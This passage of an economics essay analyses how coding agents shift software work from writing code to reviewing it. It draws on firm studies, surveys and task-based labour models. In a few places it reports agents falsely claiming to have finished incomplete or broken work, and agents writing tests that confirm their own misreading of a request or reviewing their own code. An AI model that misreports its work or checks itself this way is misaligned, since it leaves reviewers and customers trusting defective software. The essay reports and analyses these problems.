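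The table below applies Acemoglu's distinction and the four zones to ten engineering tasks. The placements are judgements because the formulas have no measured values for software work. The percentages in the last column are shares of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed.

| Task | Prediction | Cost of checking | What is observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine features | Agent: easy to learn, Safe Industrial | Moderate: tests cover the stated behaviour, but a person has to judge whether it is what the team wanted | Models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding tasks |
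| Bug fixes | Agent: easy to learn once a test reproduces the fault, Safe Industrial | Low with such a test, high for faults that come and go | 42% concentrate prompting effort on debugging |
| Tests | Agent: easy to learn, mostly Safe Industrial | Seconds to run them, much longer to see what they leave out | 53% give agents high autonomy, the most for any activity |
| Migrations | Agent: easy to learn, Safe Industrial for code, Runaway Risk for data | Low if the team can compare old and new outputs, high for lost or altered records | Time horizons reach 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers |
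| Refactoring | Agent: easy to learn, Safe Industrial for behaviour | Low for whether the program still works, high for whether it is easier to maintain | Exposed tickets, which include refactoring, speed up most; 65% notice code getting more complex, bloated or hard to maintain |
| First-pass review | Agent: easy to learn for familiar faults, Runaway Risk for others | High: a missed fault leaves no trace in the review | 12% rely on another AI tool to check agents' code |
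| Requirements | People: hard to learn, Pure Tacit | High: customers' reactions take months | 34% give agents high autonomy in planning; 65% step in because an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction |
| Architecture | People for now: hard to learn, moving from Pure Tacit to Runaway Risk | Very high: a bad choice may take years to show | 54% step in because an agent chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach |
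| Incident response | People, with help from agents: hard to learn, Human Artisan | Low for whether the service is back, high for side effects | 65% want a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code |
| Final approval | People: hard to learn, Runaway Risk if firms automate it | High: no later check comes before release | One of the four tools that Farrag and Saber examined can approve low-risk changes |

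Several tasks in the table change zone depending on what could go wrong. A migration, for example, moves a system to a new database, language or library version. The team can check it by running the same inputs through the old and new systems and comparing the outputs. But if a migration drops the second line of some customers' addresses, nobody may notice until parcels go missing, and by then the old database may be gone.

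Incident response means getting a failed service running again. A team can tell within minutes whether a fix worked, so the work is easier to check than most design work. It is hard to automate because serious failures tend to be unusual, and the right step depends on details of the system that nobody has written down. A hurried fix can also destroy data. If agents become good at incident response, it could move quickly into the Safe Industrial Zone, at least for failures that a team can undo.

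Cheaper agents can lead to worse results in tasks such as architecture, the choice of a system's main parts and how they fit together. A poor choice may cause no trouble until the team tries to change the system two years later. While agents were bad at architecture, the difficulty of checking a design mattered little, because a person did the work and remained answerable for it. An agent that produces a plausible design for a few dollars gives firms a reason to accept one that nobody has examined properly.

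AI companies often publicise the share of their new code that AI writes. That share doesn't show which of these tasks have gone to agents, because several of the tasks in the table produce little or no code. If agents wrote all of a company's code, the share would be 100% whether or not people still settled the requirements, chose the architecture and approved every merge.

### Checking work that goes to agents

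The model gives agents some of the work of checking software as well as making it. One checking task is writing tests, and developers give agents more autonomy in testing than in any other activity Wu and colleagues asked about. Another is first-pass review, in which an agent reads a change before any person does.

Catalini and colleagues define human verification as checking only what nobody has yet made measurable. Once a check becomes measurable, such as whether code passes a unit test (a test of one small piece of a program), they count it as execution, the same category as writing the code. The boundary of human work therefore moves each time someone automates a check.

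Reviewers may even speed this up, because a future model can learn from a comment explaining why a change is wrong. Catalini and colleagues list code reviews among the records that lower the cost of automation, and use the term "Codifier's Curse" for the position of experts whose oversight helps train their replacements.

Automating the checks saves a lot of time, but a check is less useful when the same agent wrote both it and the code. Suppose an issue requires an agent to let customers cancel within an hour of placing an order. The agent starts the hour when the payment arrives, and its tests pass, confirming that cancellation works 59 minutes after payment and fails after 61. But a customer who pays by bank transfer may be able to cancel two days after ordering. A colleague who independently wrote tests from the issue might have started the hour when the order was placed. A test would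 then have failed, and somebody would have asked which reading was right.

Tests written by the agent are still useful evidence that the program does what the agent understood the request to mean. Someone else has to check whether the agent understood it correctly. They can usually do this faster by reading the tests than by reading all the code, but they need to know what the team wanted and think of cases the tests leave out.

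Most developers do not rely on tests alone to check agents' code. When reviewing it, 63% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected the changed lines, and 38% relied on automated tests. They had reason to be careful, since 41% said agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

As agents take over the quick checks, people are increasingly left with checks that need knowledge of the product or a guess about the future. Total review time could fall while each remaining hour becomes harder. About half of the developers in the survey already said that spotting problems in plausible-looking code was difficult.

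### A score for whole workflows

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, try to extend Acemoglu and Restrepo's model from separate tasks to whole workflows. They argue that earlier measures assume AI automates tasks one at a time and the job survives because someone must coordinate the rest. An agent that receives a goal, plans the steps and corrects itself can also do the coordinating. The criticism is fair, and it applies to software as much as to the office jobs they study.

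Their Agentic Task Exposure score adds up the following product over all the tasks in an occupation:

ATE = Σ w × CAP × COV × V

Each term is a number from 0 to 1. The term w is the task's importance in the occupation, taken from O*NET, a US database of occupations. CAP is how well AI can do the task, and COV, the workflow coverage, is how much of it an agent can complete without handing over to a person. V is how widely firms in a region have adopted agents by a given year. A score of 0.35 counts as moderate risk and 0.65 as high risk.

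Gupta and Kumar project that 93.2% of 236 occupations in finance, law, healthcare, healthcare support, sales and administration will reach at least moderate risk in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030. The figure doesn't cover software developers, and nobody has observed the occupations studied losing the tasks in question.

Adoption (V) is the only term in the formula that changes from year to year, and Gupta and Kumar set its path in advance with an S-shaped curve. With their values for the Bay Area, V rises from about 0.60 in 2025 to 0.91 in 2030. This raises every occupation's score there by about half, regardless of what agents learn to do in the meantime. An occupation that scores 0.24 in 2025 therefore reaches moderate risk by 2030.

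The formula also fails to capture the idea behind it, that agents are more disruptive because they handle whole workflows. Like the original model, it adds up separate tasks and ignores the order of the work. Since COV can't exceed 1, including it can't raise a score.

COV depends on keywords in task descriptions. Words such as "certify", "prescribe" and "diagnose" signal legal or professional accountability and cut a task's coverage by 30%. In engineering, the listed keywords would lower the coverage of "diagnose faults in a program" but not of "approve changes for release", even though approving a release carries more accountability. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that their coverage figures are probably too high because the keywords miss many tasks whose descriptions only imply personal contact or accountability. Judges are among the occupations they highlight for high scores.

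The argument about jobs also relies on review taking little human time. In the example, an agent closes a company's monthly books at 80% of a human bookkeeper's quality, and one person catches the errors of fifty such agents. The firm then has good reason to abolish the bookkeepers' jobs and keep a small team for exceptions. But in a 160-hour month, that person has only about three hours to find and fix the errors in each set of books.

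## Whether reviewing and directing agents counts as new work for people

Coding agents have created plenty of work for developers, who now explain tasks to agents, supervise them and read much more code than before. In the task-based model, each of these tasks produces a reinstatement effect only if it is new.

If people review more code because agents write more of it, that is a productivity effect, since demand has grown for a task that programmers have done since the 1970s. N, the right-hand end of the line of tasks, doesn't move, and at σ = 1 labour's share doesn't change either. Writing specifications for agents, supervising several of them at once and building environments where they can test their work are more plausibly new tasks. But a new task helps workers only while people do it better than machines, and agents may soon take over some of this directing.

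### What changed at 655 firms

The most detailed evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which follows software work from the first line of code to the finished feature. Its data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and combine records from GitHub, the issue tracker Jira, staff lists, calendars and AI tools. The 14 November version, which Woodruff (2026) summarises in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, covers 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026.

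Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes over the same months at firms that had not. If pull requests rose by 30% in the first group and 5% in the second, Chen and Stratton would attribute about 25 percentage points of the increase to the agents. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design.

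The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and small trials take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with how fast a firm is growing. But a new head of engineering might bring in agents and reorganise the teams in the same month, and the estimated effect of the agents would then include the effect of the reorganisation.

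The estimated effects grew between the August version, which covered 718 firms up to March 2026, and the November one:

| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change; a rise above 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline |

Autocomplete and chat assistants had much smaller effects. In the August version, the estimated increases were 12% in lines of code, 9% in commits and 5% in pull requests, and only the increase in commits was statistically significant.

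An issue counts as resolved once the code for it is in use, so resolved issues are a better measure of output than lines of code. The November estimate is above the limit in the August version. The two versions cover different firms and months, and agents improved in between, so both could be right. In August, Chen and Stratton also found no sign that issues had become larger, which would have hidden a rise in output.

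In the November figures Woodruff reports, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, reviews took 58.5% longer once begun, and reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%.

In a 40-hour week, these percentage changes amount to about an hour each. The Microsoft developers whom Kumar and colleagues surveyed would have spent about 4.4 hours of that week coding new features and 2 hours reviewing. The changes would reduce coding to 3.4 hours and increase review to 2.9. The total would hardly shrink, but review's share of it would grow from under a third to nearly half. The shift would be larger if coding were defined more broadly to include debugging.

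Firms did not clearly cut staff either. For agents, the August version of Chen and Stratton's study rules out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers alone is less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so one engineering job in ten could still have been lost.

The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption. Woodruff, who had argued a few days earlier that most teams were rubber-stamping agents' code, withdrew the claim after seeing this result. He cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably better run than most, and that bug-report counts are weak evidence about serious failures, which the study does not measure. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-written commits, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated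 code.

Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review keeps its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031, or about 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, or about 35% a year.

Engineers may not be better off in the second future. Output would be 2.8 times as large as in the first, but if review speeds up because machines take it over, labour's share falls. If software prices stayed the same, engineers would earn more in total only if they kept at least 36% of the share they would have had with slow review. If software became cheaper, they would need to keep more. If people themselves reviewed faster, with smaller changes and clearer tests, they would keep the task. Five years is also a long time to extrapolate, since the technology's reported effect on pull requests rose by half between two versions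 of the same paper.

### Why extra review is mostly old work

Pull requests rose by 35.7% and review labour by 43.4%, so review labour per pull request rose by only about 6%. Most of the extra review is therefore the same task done more often. The much longer review times don't contradict this, because a pull request can stay open all day while its reviewer spends ten minutes reading it. Both figures are estimates, so the 6% is rough.

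If agents' code does take longer to check, a reviewer gets through fewer changes in an hour, so a(z) falls. With σ below 1, lower productivity in people's tasks raises the weight of those tasks in production, so labour's share rises while output falls. The method that Acemoglu and Restrepo applied to US industries counts an unexplained rise in labour's share as reinstatement. It would therefore count this rise as new work for people, although an old task has only become harder.

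Some of the extra reviewing may also be work that people used to do earlier in the process. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), Harjot Gill, who runs the review-tool company CodeRabbit, says that product managers used to prune the list of proposed features because engineers' time was expensive. Now anyone can turn an idea into code, so the reviewer is the first person to ask whether the team wants it. Gill has a product to sell, but the mechanism is plausible. In the cancellation example, the feature might already be built when a reviewer has to decide whether customers should be able to cancel at all. Deciding what to build is also an old task, but it is hard to do well at that stage.

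### Tasks that arrived with agents

A specification for an agent is largely a statement of requirements, which teams have always needed. The new work is writing down what a colleague would already know. A developer who has worked at the shop for a year knows that the warehouse packs orders within ten minutes and that bank transfers take two days to arrive. An agent has this information only if somebody has recorded it where the agent will find it.

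Supervising several agents at once is more clearly new. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of OpenAI Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. A team leader also follows several people's work, but those people take days over a task and can notice when their instructions make no sense. Agents may finish within minutes and all need an answer at the same time. The developer Simon Willison has described being mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. from supervising them.

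Agents also need a test environment. For order cancellation, this could be a copy of the shop with invented customers, an imitation payment service and a clock that the agent can move forward to the 61st minute. Teams had test environments long before agents, but these were often incomplete because developers could guess how the missing parts behaved. An agent working alone can correct only the mistakes that show up in its environment. Building a better environment takes skilled work, but thousands of agent runs can then use it. Demand for this work may therefore grow much more slowly than the amount of code.

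These tasks are real, but there is little evidence that they take up much of developers' time. Most Codex users don't run three agents at the same time even once a week, and many of them are not developers. Jellyfish reports no observable shift towards higher-value work in an early version of Chen and Stratton's study, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. That version came before most of the growth in agents, so the shift may have started since. It could also be hard to see in the data, because writing instructions for agents leaves few traces in GitHub.

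### How long the new tasks last

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation reaches the newest tasks last. That assumption was reasonable for much of the twentieth century's new work, but it may be wrong for directing agents.

Suppose machines do the tasks up to I = 0.6, N is 1 and σ is 1, so that labour's share is 0.4. New tasks in directing agents raise N to 1.05 and labour's share to 0.45. If agents then learn those tasks before any of the older tasks that people still do, labour's share falls back to 0.4, although the new tasks have raised output.

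Developers seem to have less need to split work into pieces for agents now that they can hand over longer tasks. In March 2025, when the longest time horizon was about an hour, a developer who wanted an agent to build a day's worth of software had to divide the job into small steps and hand them over one at a time. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

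People may also spend less time writing instructions. According to the same study, 26.6% of Codex users use "skills", which are shared instructions for complex workflows. One person can write a skill for a whole team, so the others don't have to. Agents could also take over supervision if they can coordinate other agents, as Gupta and Kumar expect. Work that depends on facts from outside the codebase, such as what customers complain about, will probably stay with people for longer.

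The older task of reviewing code is no safer from automation. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's study, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, although people still did most of the reviewing. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 82% of 2,590 respondents had used AI for review, and four-fifths of those used it at least half the time. The survey did not support the idea that these tools remove the difficulty of keeping up with the volume of changes, and the interviews suggest that the volume may be what drives people to adopt them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company where the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, so AI did replace some human review there.

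### What expertise the remaining work needs

The basic model explains little about how losing one task changes the rest of a job. David Autor and Neil Thompson address this in *Expertise* (2025) by treating an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some of which need scarce skills. If a machine removes the inexpert tasks, experts spend more of their time on work that few others can do. Their wages rise, but the occupation employs fewer people because fewer qualify for it. If it removes the expert tasks instead, more people can do the job, so employment rises and wages fall.

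Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, with opposite effects on wages and employment. Accounting clerks mainly lost simple bookkeeping and data entry, and their remaining work required more specialised knowledge. Their wages rose and their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost some of their more demanding tasks, and their wages fell and their numbers rose. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across US occupations over four decades. They measured the expertise a task requires by how specialised the vocabulary in its official description was, so the result depends on how officials worded the descriptions.

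Writing a routine feature is fairly inexpert work for a developer who has spent ten years on a system, but reviewing a change to that system takes knowledge that few people have. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's study, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. This suggests that developers' jobs are changing as the accounting clerks' did, with better pay for those who know a system well and fewer openings for those who don't. But if agents become good at architecture and at explaining unfamiliar code, they will take over expert tasks too, and people with less training could do more of the remaining work.

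Demand for workers also depends on how evenly AI affects the tasks in a job. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measured how exposed workers' tasks were to AI between 2010 and 2023. In the paper's model, firms want fewer people in an occupation when the average exposure of its tasks is high. For a given average, they want more people when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks.

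Suppose a developer divides a 40-hour week equally among ten tasks. If AI takes over two of them completely, the developer has eight more hours for the other eight tasks, which are at least as valuable as before. The firm may even want more developers if a shortage of those eight kinds of work was holding it back. If AI instead does a fifth of every task, the average exposure is the same and it also frees eight hours, but the developer has no untouched task to move to.

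In an earlier version of the paper, Hampole and colleagues found little overall effect on employment. Demand fell in the most exposed occupations relative to others, but firms that used AI became more productive and employed more people in all occupations. The data predate coding agents, so the mechanism is more useful here than the estimate.

The model would predict the shift from coding to review at the firms Chen and Stratton studied if AI mainly affected the writing of code. Agents can now also fix bugs, write tests, carry out migrations and do a first pass of review. As agents take on more tasks, the average exposure of developers' tasks rises and becomes less concentrated, and both changes reduce demand for developers.

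### The case that engineers will keep their jobs

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they divide software work into three layers: deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something that the team can answer for. AI has shrunk the middle layer. They cite the finding by Demirer and colleagues that agents increase the amount of code far more than the number of releases, which rose by 30%. They argue that better models alone will not take over the other two layers, because both depend on people who understand the code, the business and its surroundings, and because somebody must be accountable.

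Once AI can make a decision, a company's competitors can use it to make the same one, so the decision no longer gives the company an advantage. People then move on to harder decisions. Software keeps getting more complicated, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no limit to this process. They also expect cheaper software to raise demand so much that companies will need more engineers.

Narayanan and Kapoor found no good example of AI replacing engineers in the layoffs they examined. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs and gave AI as the reason, but its workforce had more than tripled during the pandemic and it was under financial pressure. New York asks firms that announce mass layoffs to say whether automation was a cause. By late May 2026, only one firm had said it was, and that firm accounted for 46 of about 25,000 lost jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may have reasons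 not to report automation as a cause.

Layoffs are a poor test of AI's effect on employment, since firms can also shrink by not replacing people who leave. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research by Federal Reserve economists that found US employment of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After three years, that means roughly 9% fewer jobs than there would otherwise have been, though some of the missing engineers may have become self-employed, and the study could not count them. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its models, also reports few layoffs but reduced hiring.

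A big fall in labour's share would make Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast wrong unless demand were very elastic. If that share and software prices both halved, the amount of software sold would have to quadruple to keep the wage bill steady. That requires a price elasticity of about 2, meaning that each 1% cut in price raises the amount sold by about 2%. They would probably reply that labour's share won't fall by half, because people keep the outer layers. Their evidence that demand is elastic is mostly historical, such as the hundred million lines of code in a modern car. They also mention that AI increased the number of mobile apps but not how much people used them. They think business software has more room to grow, which seems right, since a company can automate another process without anyone spending more time at a screen.

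The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that, even if they are right about the sandwich, its outer layers may need few people. They defend the delivery layer on two grounds. First, today's AI is too unreliable for teams to ship important code without testing and understanding it. But this is a limit on capability, which they say does not explain why the outer layers have resisted automation, and it weakens as agents improve. Second, society can choose to keep people accountable through law, policy and shared norms. It can, but a rule that a person must answer for every release does not limit how many releases one person may answer for. A firm could comply by having one engineer approve the work of fifty agents, much as in Gupta and Kumar's bookkeeping example.

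Narayanan and Kapoor think badly supervised agents are rare, and that stories about them spread because such cases are unusual. A survey reported by Kerner gives some reason to doubt that they are rare. Of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written, and only 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey, and some of those organisations surely have a person look at the code afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the lack of data on poorly supervised use in high-stakes work one of the most critical gaps today.

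They also doubt that people outside the profession will take over the work, because earlier languages such as COBOL and SQL raised the same hope and never fulfilled it. But Johnston and colleagues found that the fastest growth in Codex use in the first half of 2026 came from outside its original audience of software developers. Codex can also do other office work, so many of these users may never build a program. If a lawyer uses it to build a tool for checking contracts, the new work goes to a person, as the reinstatement effect requires, but not to a software engineer.

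## Why human review limits how much software is shipped

A lawyer who builds a contract-checking tool with an agent still has to test whether it works before relying on it. Likewise, a software team's code becomes useful only after someone has integrated it into the product, checked it and released it. Agents' output and human effort are therefore complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, and a shortage of either limits how much usable software results.

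One developer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that reviewing what an agent produced in one go typically took three to four times as long as producing it. At that ratio, 20 minutes of agent work needs 60 to 80 minutes of review, and an agent that worked instantly would shorten the whole job by only a fifth to a quarter.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula for output allows tasks to be complements, but it doesn't put them in order. Demirer and colleagues model the tasks as a sequence and estimate how much of a gain in coding remains at release.

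### A model with layers

The model's six layers run from lines of code to releases. Each layer combines what arrives from the layer below with the effort added at that point:

y(s) = [ α × y(s−1)^ρ + (1−α) × e(s)^ρ ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here y(s) is the output of layer s, e(s) is the effort added there, and α is the weight on the input from below. σ is again an elasticity of substitution, now between that input and the added effort. If σ is above 1, plentiful code can make up for scarce review. If σ is close to 0, extra code adds almost nothing unless people have time to review it.

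The effort can come from people or from AI:

e = B × h₁ + min(a, φ × h₂)

In the formula, h₁ is the number of hours people spend doing the work themselves, and B is the factor by which AI speeds them up. People spend another h₂ hours reviewing AI output, where a is the amount of that output and φ is how much of it a person can review in an hour. Only the smaller of a and φh₂, the total amount people can review, is counted. If agents produce 40 changes, but reviewers have five hours and can review four changes an hour, only 20 changes count.

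When σ is below 1, each layer passes on only part of the gain from the layer below. A tool that helps near the end of the sequence may therefore increase releases more than a much more impressive tool that only writes code. Autocomplete acts on the bottom layer, so its effect shrinks at each of the five layers above, whereas the effect of an agent that produces whole pull requests shrinks at only two.

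Two assumptions limit how far the model applies. The first is that AI output is worth nothing until a person has reviewed it, but a firm can release code that nobody has read. The second is that the layers are fixed, whereas in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) firms choose which steps to join together.

### How much of the gain reached users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who had started using one of the three kinds of tool. They matched each one with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI without leaving a trace in public code. They compared each developer's weekly output with that person's average over the eleven weeks before adoption. The figures below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the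 first burst of experimenting had passed.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Agent beside the developer | Agent working alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
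| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate | about 30% |

The last column is the sum of the other three, but the autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. Agents working alone cannot publish a release, so they contribute nothing to the 30%.

When agents work beside the developer, lines of code rise by 741% and releases by 20%. Elestio's *AI writes code 7x faster shipping it is the new bottleneck*, a company blog post, wrongly credits autonomous agents with the 741% and contrasts it with a 10% rise in releases, which is the estimate for autocomplete. The error matters for oversight because most of the extra code did not lead to extra releases even with a developer there to watch the agents.

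Developers tend to try new tools when they are busy, which could make any tool look productive. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to two tools without AI. The effect of GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, faded. Developers who adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different machines, kept a 23% increase in commits. Even if all of that increase came from developers being busy, it would account for only about a fifth of the 109% increase for agents beside the developer.

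The percentages are averages over developers, and the least active developers gained most. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the two together produce only 11% more. The release figures cover only about 14,000 of some 121,000 agent users, because the method only works for developers who had already published something in the weeks before adoption. Of the three tools with separate release estimates, only Claude Code shows a clear increase, of 29%. The estimates for Codex and for GitHub's agent that works beside the developer are close to zero, with wide margins of error.

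A bigger problem is how the study measures releases. For each week, it counts how many of a developer's recent projects published one, so a team that publishes a new version every month gets the same count whether the version contains three new features or nine. Part of the gap between commits and releases may therefore come from fixed release schedules. Lines of code are also a poor measure, because agents write wordier code. The gap is probably still real, since Chen and Stratton also found that resolved issues rose much less than pull requests.

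The data also don't show that review alone causes the gap. The effort added at each layer includes design, coordination and testing, and a lone developer with a public project may have no reviewer. The largest loss in the table, between lines and files, occurs well before a colleague sees the change. The evidence that review in particular slows firms down comes from Chen and Stratton, who found longer review times and a larger share of changes sent back for revision.

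The study's measures of quality are weaker still. Demirer and colleagues could infer quality only from how many people rated or downloaded the finished apps. They did not count defects or security holes, and they cannot tell whether reviewers understood what they approved. A long review queue could equally mean that reviewers read carefully or that they leave changes untouched for days and then approve them without reading them.

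Even released software may not attract users. About 100,000 new iPhone apps came out in April 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat. During 2025, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or people have no more attention to give. Data from GitHub's public projects and the app stores don't cover software that companies write for their own use, where the limits may differ.

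### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

To estimate σ, Demirer and colleagues used only the autocomplete results, because autocomplete affects a single layer. If the material from below grows by a factor A and human effort by a factor R, a layer's output grows by the factor G:

G = [ θ × A^ρ + (1−θ) × R^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

θ is the percentage by which the layer's output rises when the material from below rises by 1%. With R fixed at 1, the best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. From the 228% rise in lines of code, the formula then gives increases of 55% in files, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases. The measured increases were 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%.

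That is a good fit, but it uses two adjustable numbers to match five results and assumes that both are the same at every layer. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive, and it describes a tool from 2022. For agents that work beside the developer, the same numbers predict a 9% rise in releases, less than half of what the study found. This is probably because these agents also help with commits and pull requests, so less of the gain depends on unaided human effort.

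Suppose review is a team's only human stage. The team's output depends equally on the code it writes and the review it can carry out (θ = 0.5), and the elasticity is low (σ = 0.25).

| Code written | Review capacity | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Same as before | 100 |
| Three times as much | Same as before | 124 |
| Unlimited | Same as before | 126 |
| Same as before | 20% more | 108 |
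| Three times as much | 20% more | 148 |

With review capacity fixed, tripling the amount of code raises output by 24%, and adding even more code can't raise it by more than 26%. Tripling the code and also increasing review capacity by 20% doubles the gain to 48%.

The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. With the same equal weights, unlimited code would double output if σ were 0.5 and multiply it by eight if σ were 0.75. If σ were 1, there would be no ceiling. An estimate from autocomplete is therefore weak evidence of how much software teams will ship in 2027, but better evidence that a ceiling exists. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, output also levels off if review keeps its present pace.

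### Why scarce review is worth shortening

Agents make review more valuable. In the example, a fifth more review capacity raises output by 8% before the team has agents and by 19% after its code has tripled. If the team's software was worth $1 million a year at the start, the extra capacity would add about $82,000 a year before agents and $236,000 afterwards.

This gives firms a reason to hire more reviewers and pay them better. Demirer suggests moving people and money to the later stages of development, including merging, release and maintenance, as Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* But skilled reviewers are hard to find, and a firm can also get the same $236,000 if its current reviewers handle more changes.

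In the layered model, φ is the amount of AI output that a person can review in an hour. It rises when agents write clearer code or reviewers get better tools, but also when reviewers stop reading carefully. If the reviewers in the example spend half as long on each change, φ doubles in the formula and output rises from 124 to 231. By this calculation, rushing is worthwhile unless it destroys at least 46% of the value of everything the team ships.

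For most teams, that figure overstates the temptation to rush review, because it relies on the autocomplete estimate and assumes customers would want that much more software. Still, the gain from rushing appears within weeks, while the losses may take years to appear and may fall on customers whose data the product leaks. A firm that considers only the effects it can see this quarter will therefore set its standard of review too low.

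Firms can also automate the checking. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) observes that companies often budget for AI licences before they budget for checking the resulting changes, and compares this to a factory that adds machines without adding inspectors. It expects companies to respond by automating low-risk checks and having people focus on high-risk ones. But teams can't always tell in advance which changes are risky. For example, extending the order-cancellation deadline from 60 minutes to 90 changes only one number, but it might let customers cancel orders that have already left the warehouse.

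Some companies now consider additional human review dangerous. *Entering the AI software factory era*, by LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for controlling software releases, describes agents that handle the company's pull requests and reviews. LaunchDarkly says it ships three times as much code as it did three months earlier, and that another "review ritual" would increase risk because the code keeps changing while people deliberate. This is partly right, since a change that waits for a week may no longer fit the code around it. But LaunchDarkly also profits when customers rely on release controls instead of review, and its figure measures the amount of code, which is the least informative measure of useful output.

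The layered model assumes that unreviewed AI output is worth nothing, so a firm gains nothing by skipping review. In practice, a change merged unread may work perfectly well. The model therefore leaves out the easiest way around the review bottleneck.

Individual developers are similarly tempted to submit an agent's change without checking it, which saves them perhaps half an hour but leaves somebody else to do the checking. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) describes reviewers' time and expertise as a shared resource that contributors can use up. If everyone on the team submits unchecked changes, the reviewers run short of time and can miss defects, especially as generated code tends to look competent.

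Demirer also recommends using AI to cut the red tape around approvals. Much of it deserves cutting, such as a second signature from a manager who never reads the code. But he limits this advice to processes that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. A good part of code review does depend on such knowledge, such as how quickly the warehouse packs an order. Useful and useless approvals both slow down the release, and an outsider may not be able to tell them apart.

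### Whether freed time makes review better

A more hopeful argument is that automation gives people time to do their remaining tasks well. It builds on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In that model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spreads the freed time over the others and does them better, which the paper calls the focus mechanism.

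Suppose a developer has nine hours for a feature and divides them equally between design, coding and review. If the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the feature's value is the product of the three qualities, the feature is worth 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Now an agent takes over the coding but achieves a quality of only 2. The developer can spend 4.5 hours each on design and review, so the feature is worth 4.5 × 2 × 4.5 = 40.5, which is 50% more than before, even though the agent codes worse than the developer did.

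Handing over the review as well, to an agent that also achieves a quality of 2, would lower the feature's value. The developer would have nine hours for design, but the feature would be worth only 9 × 2 × 2 = 36. If the developer were still coding by hand, handing over the review would raise the feature's value. In this example, automating the coding makes it better to keep human review.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that scores that add up the exposure of separate tasks, such as Gupta and Kumar's, overstate displacement when tasks are complements. They also find that partial automation can raise workers' income, because better machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans cautions that the effect on wages is hard to predict when full automation becomes a credible prospect, because the worker's contribution may be worth more than ever but the firm has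 a better alternative to paying for it.

The argument's weak point for oversight is that it assumes the developer in the example still makes only one feature. An agent that writes code in minutes makes it easy to start three. Reviewers will have more time for each change only if total review time grows faster than the number of changes.

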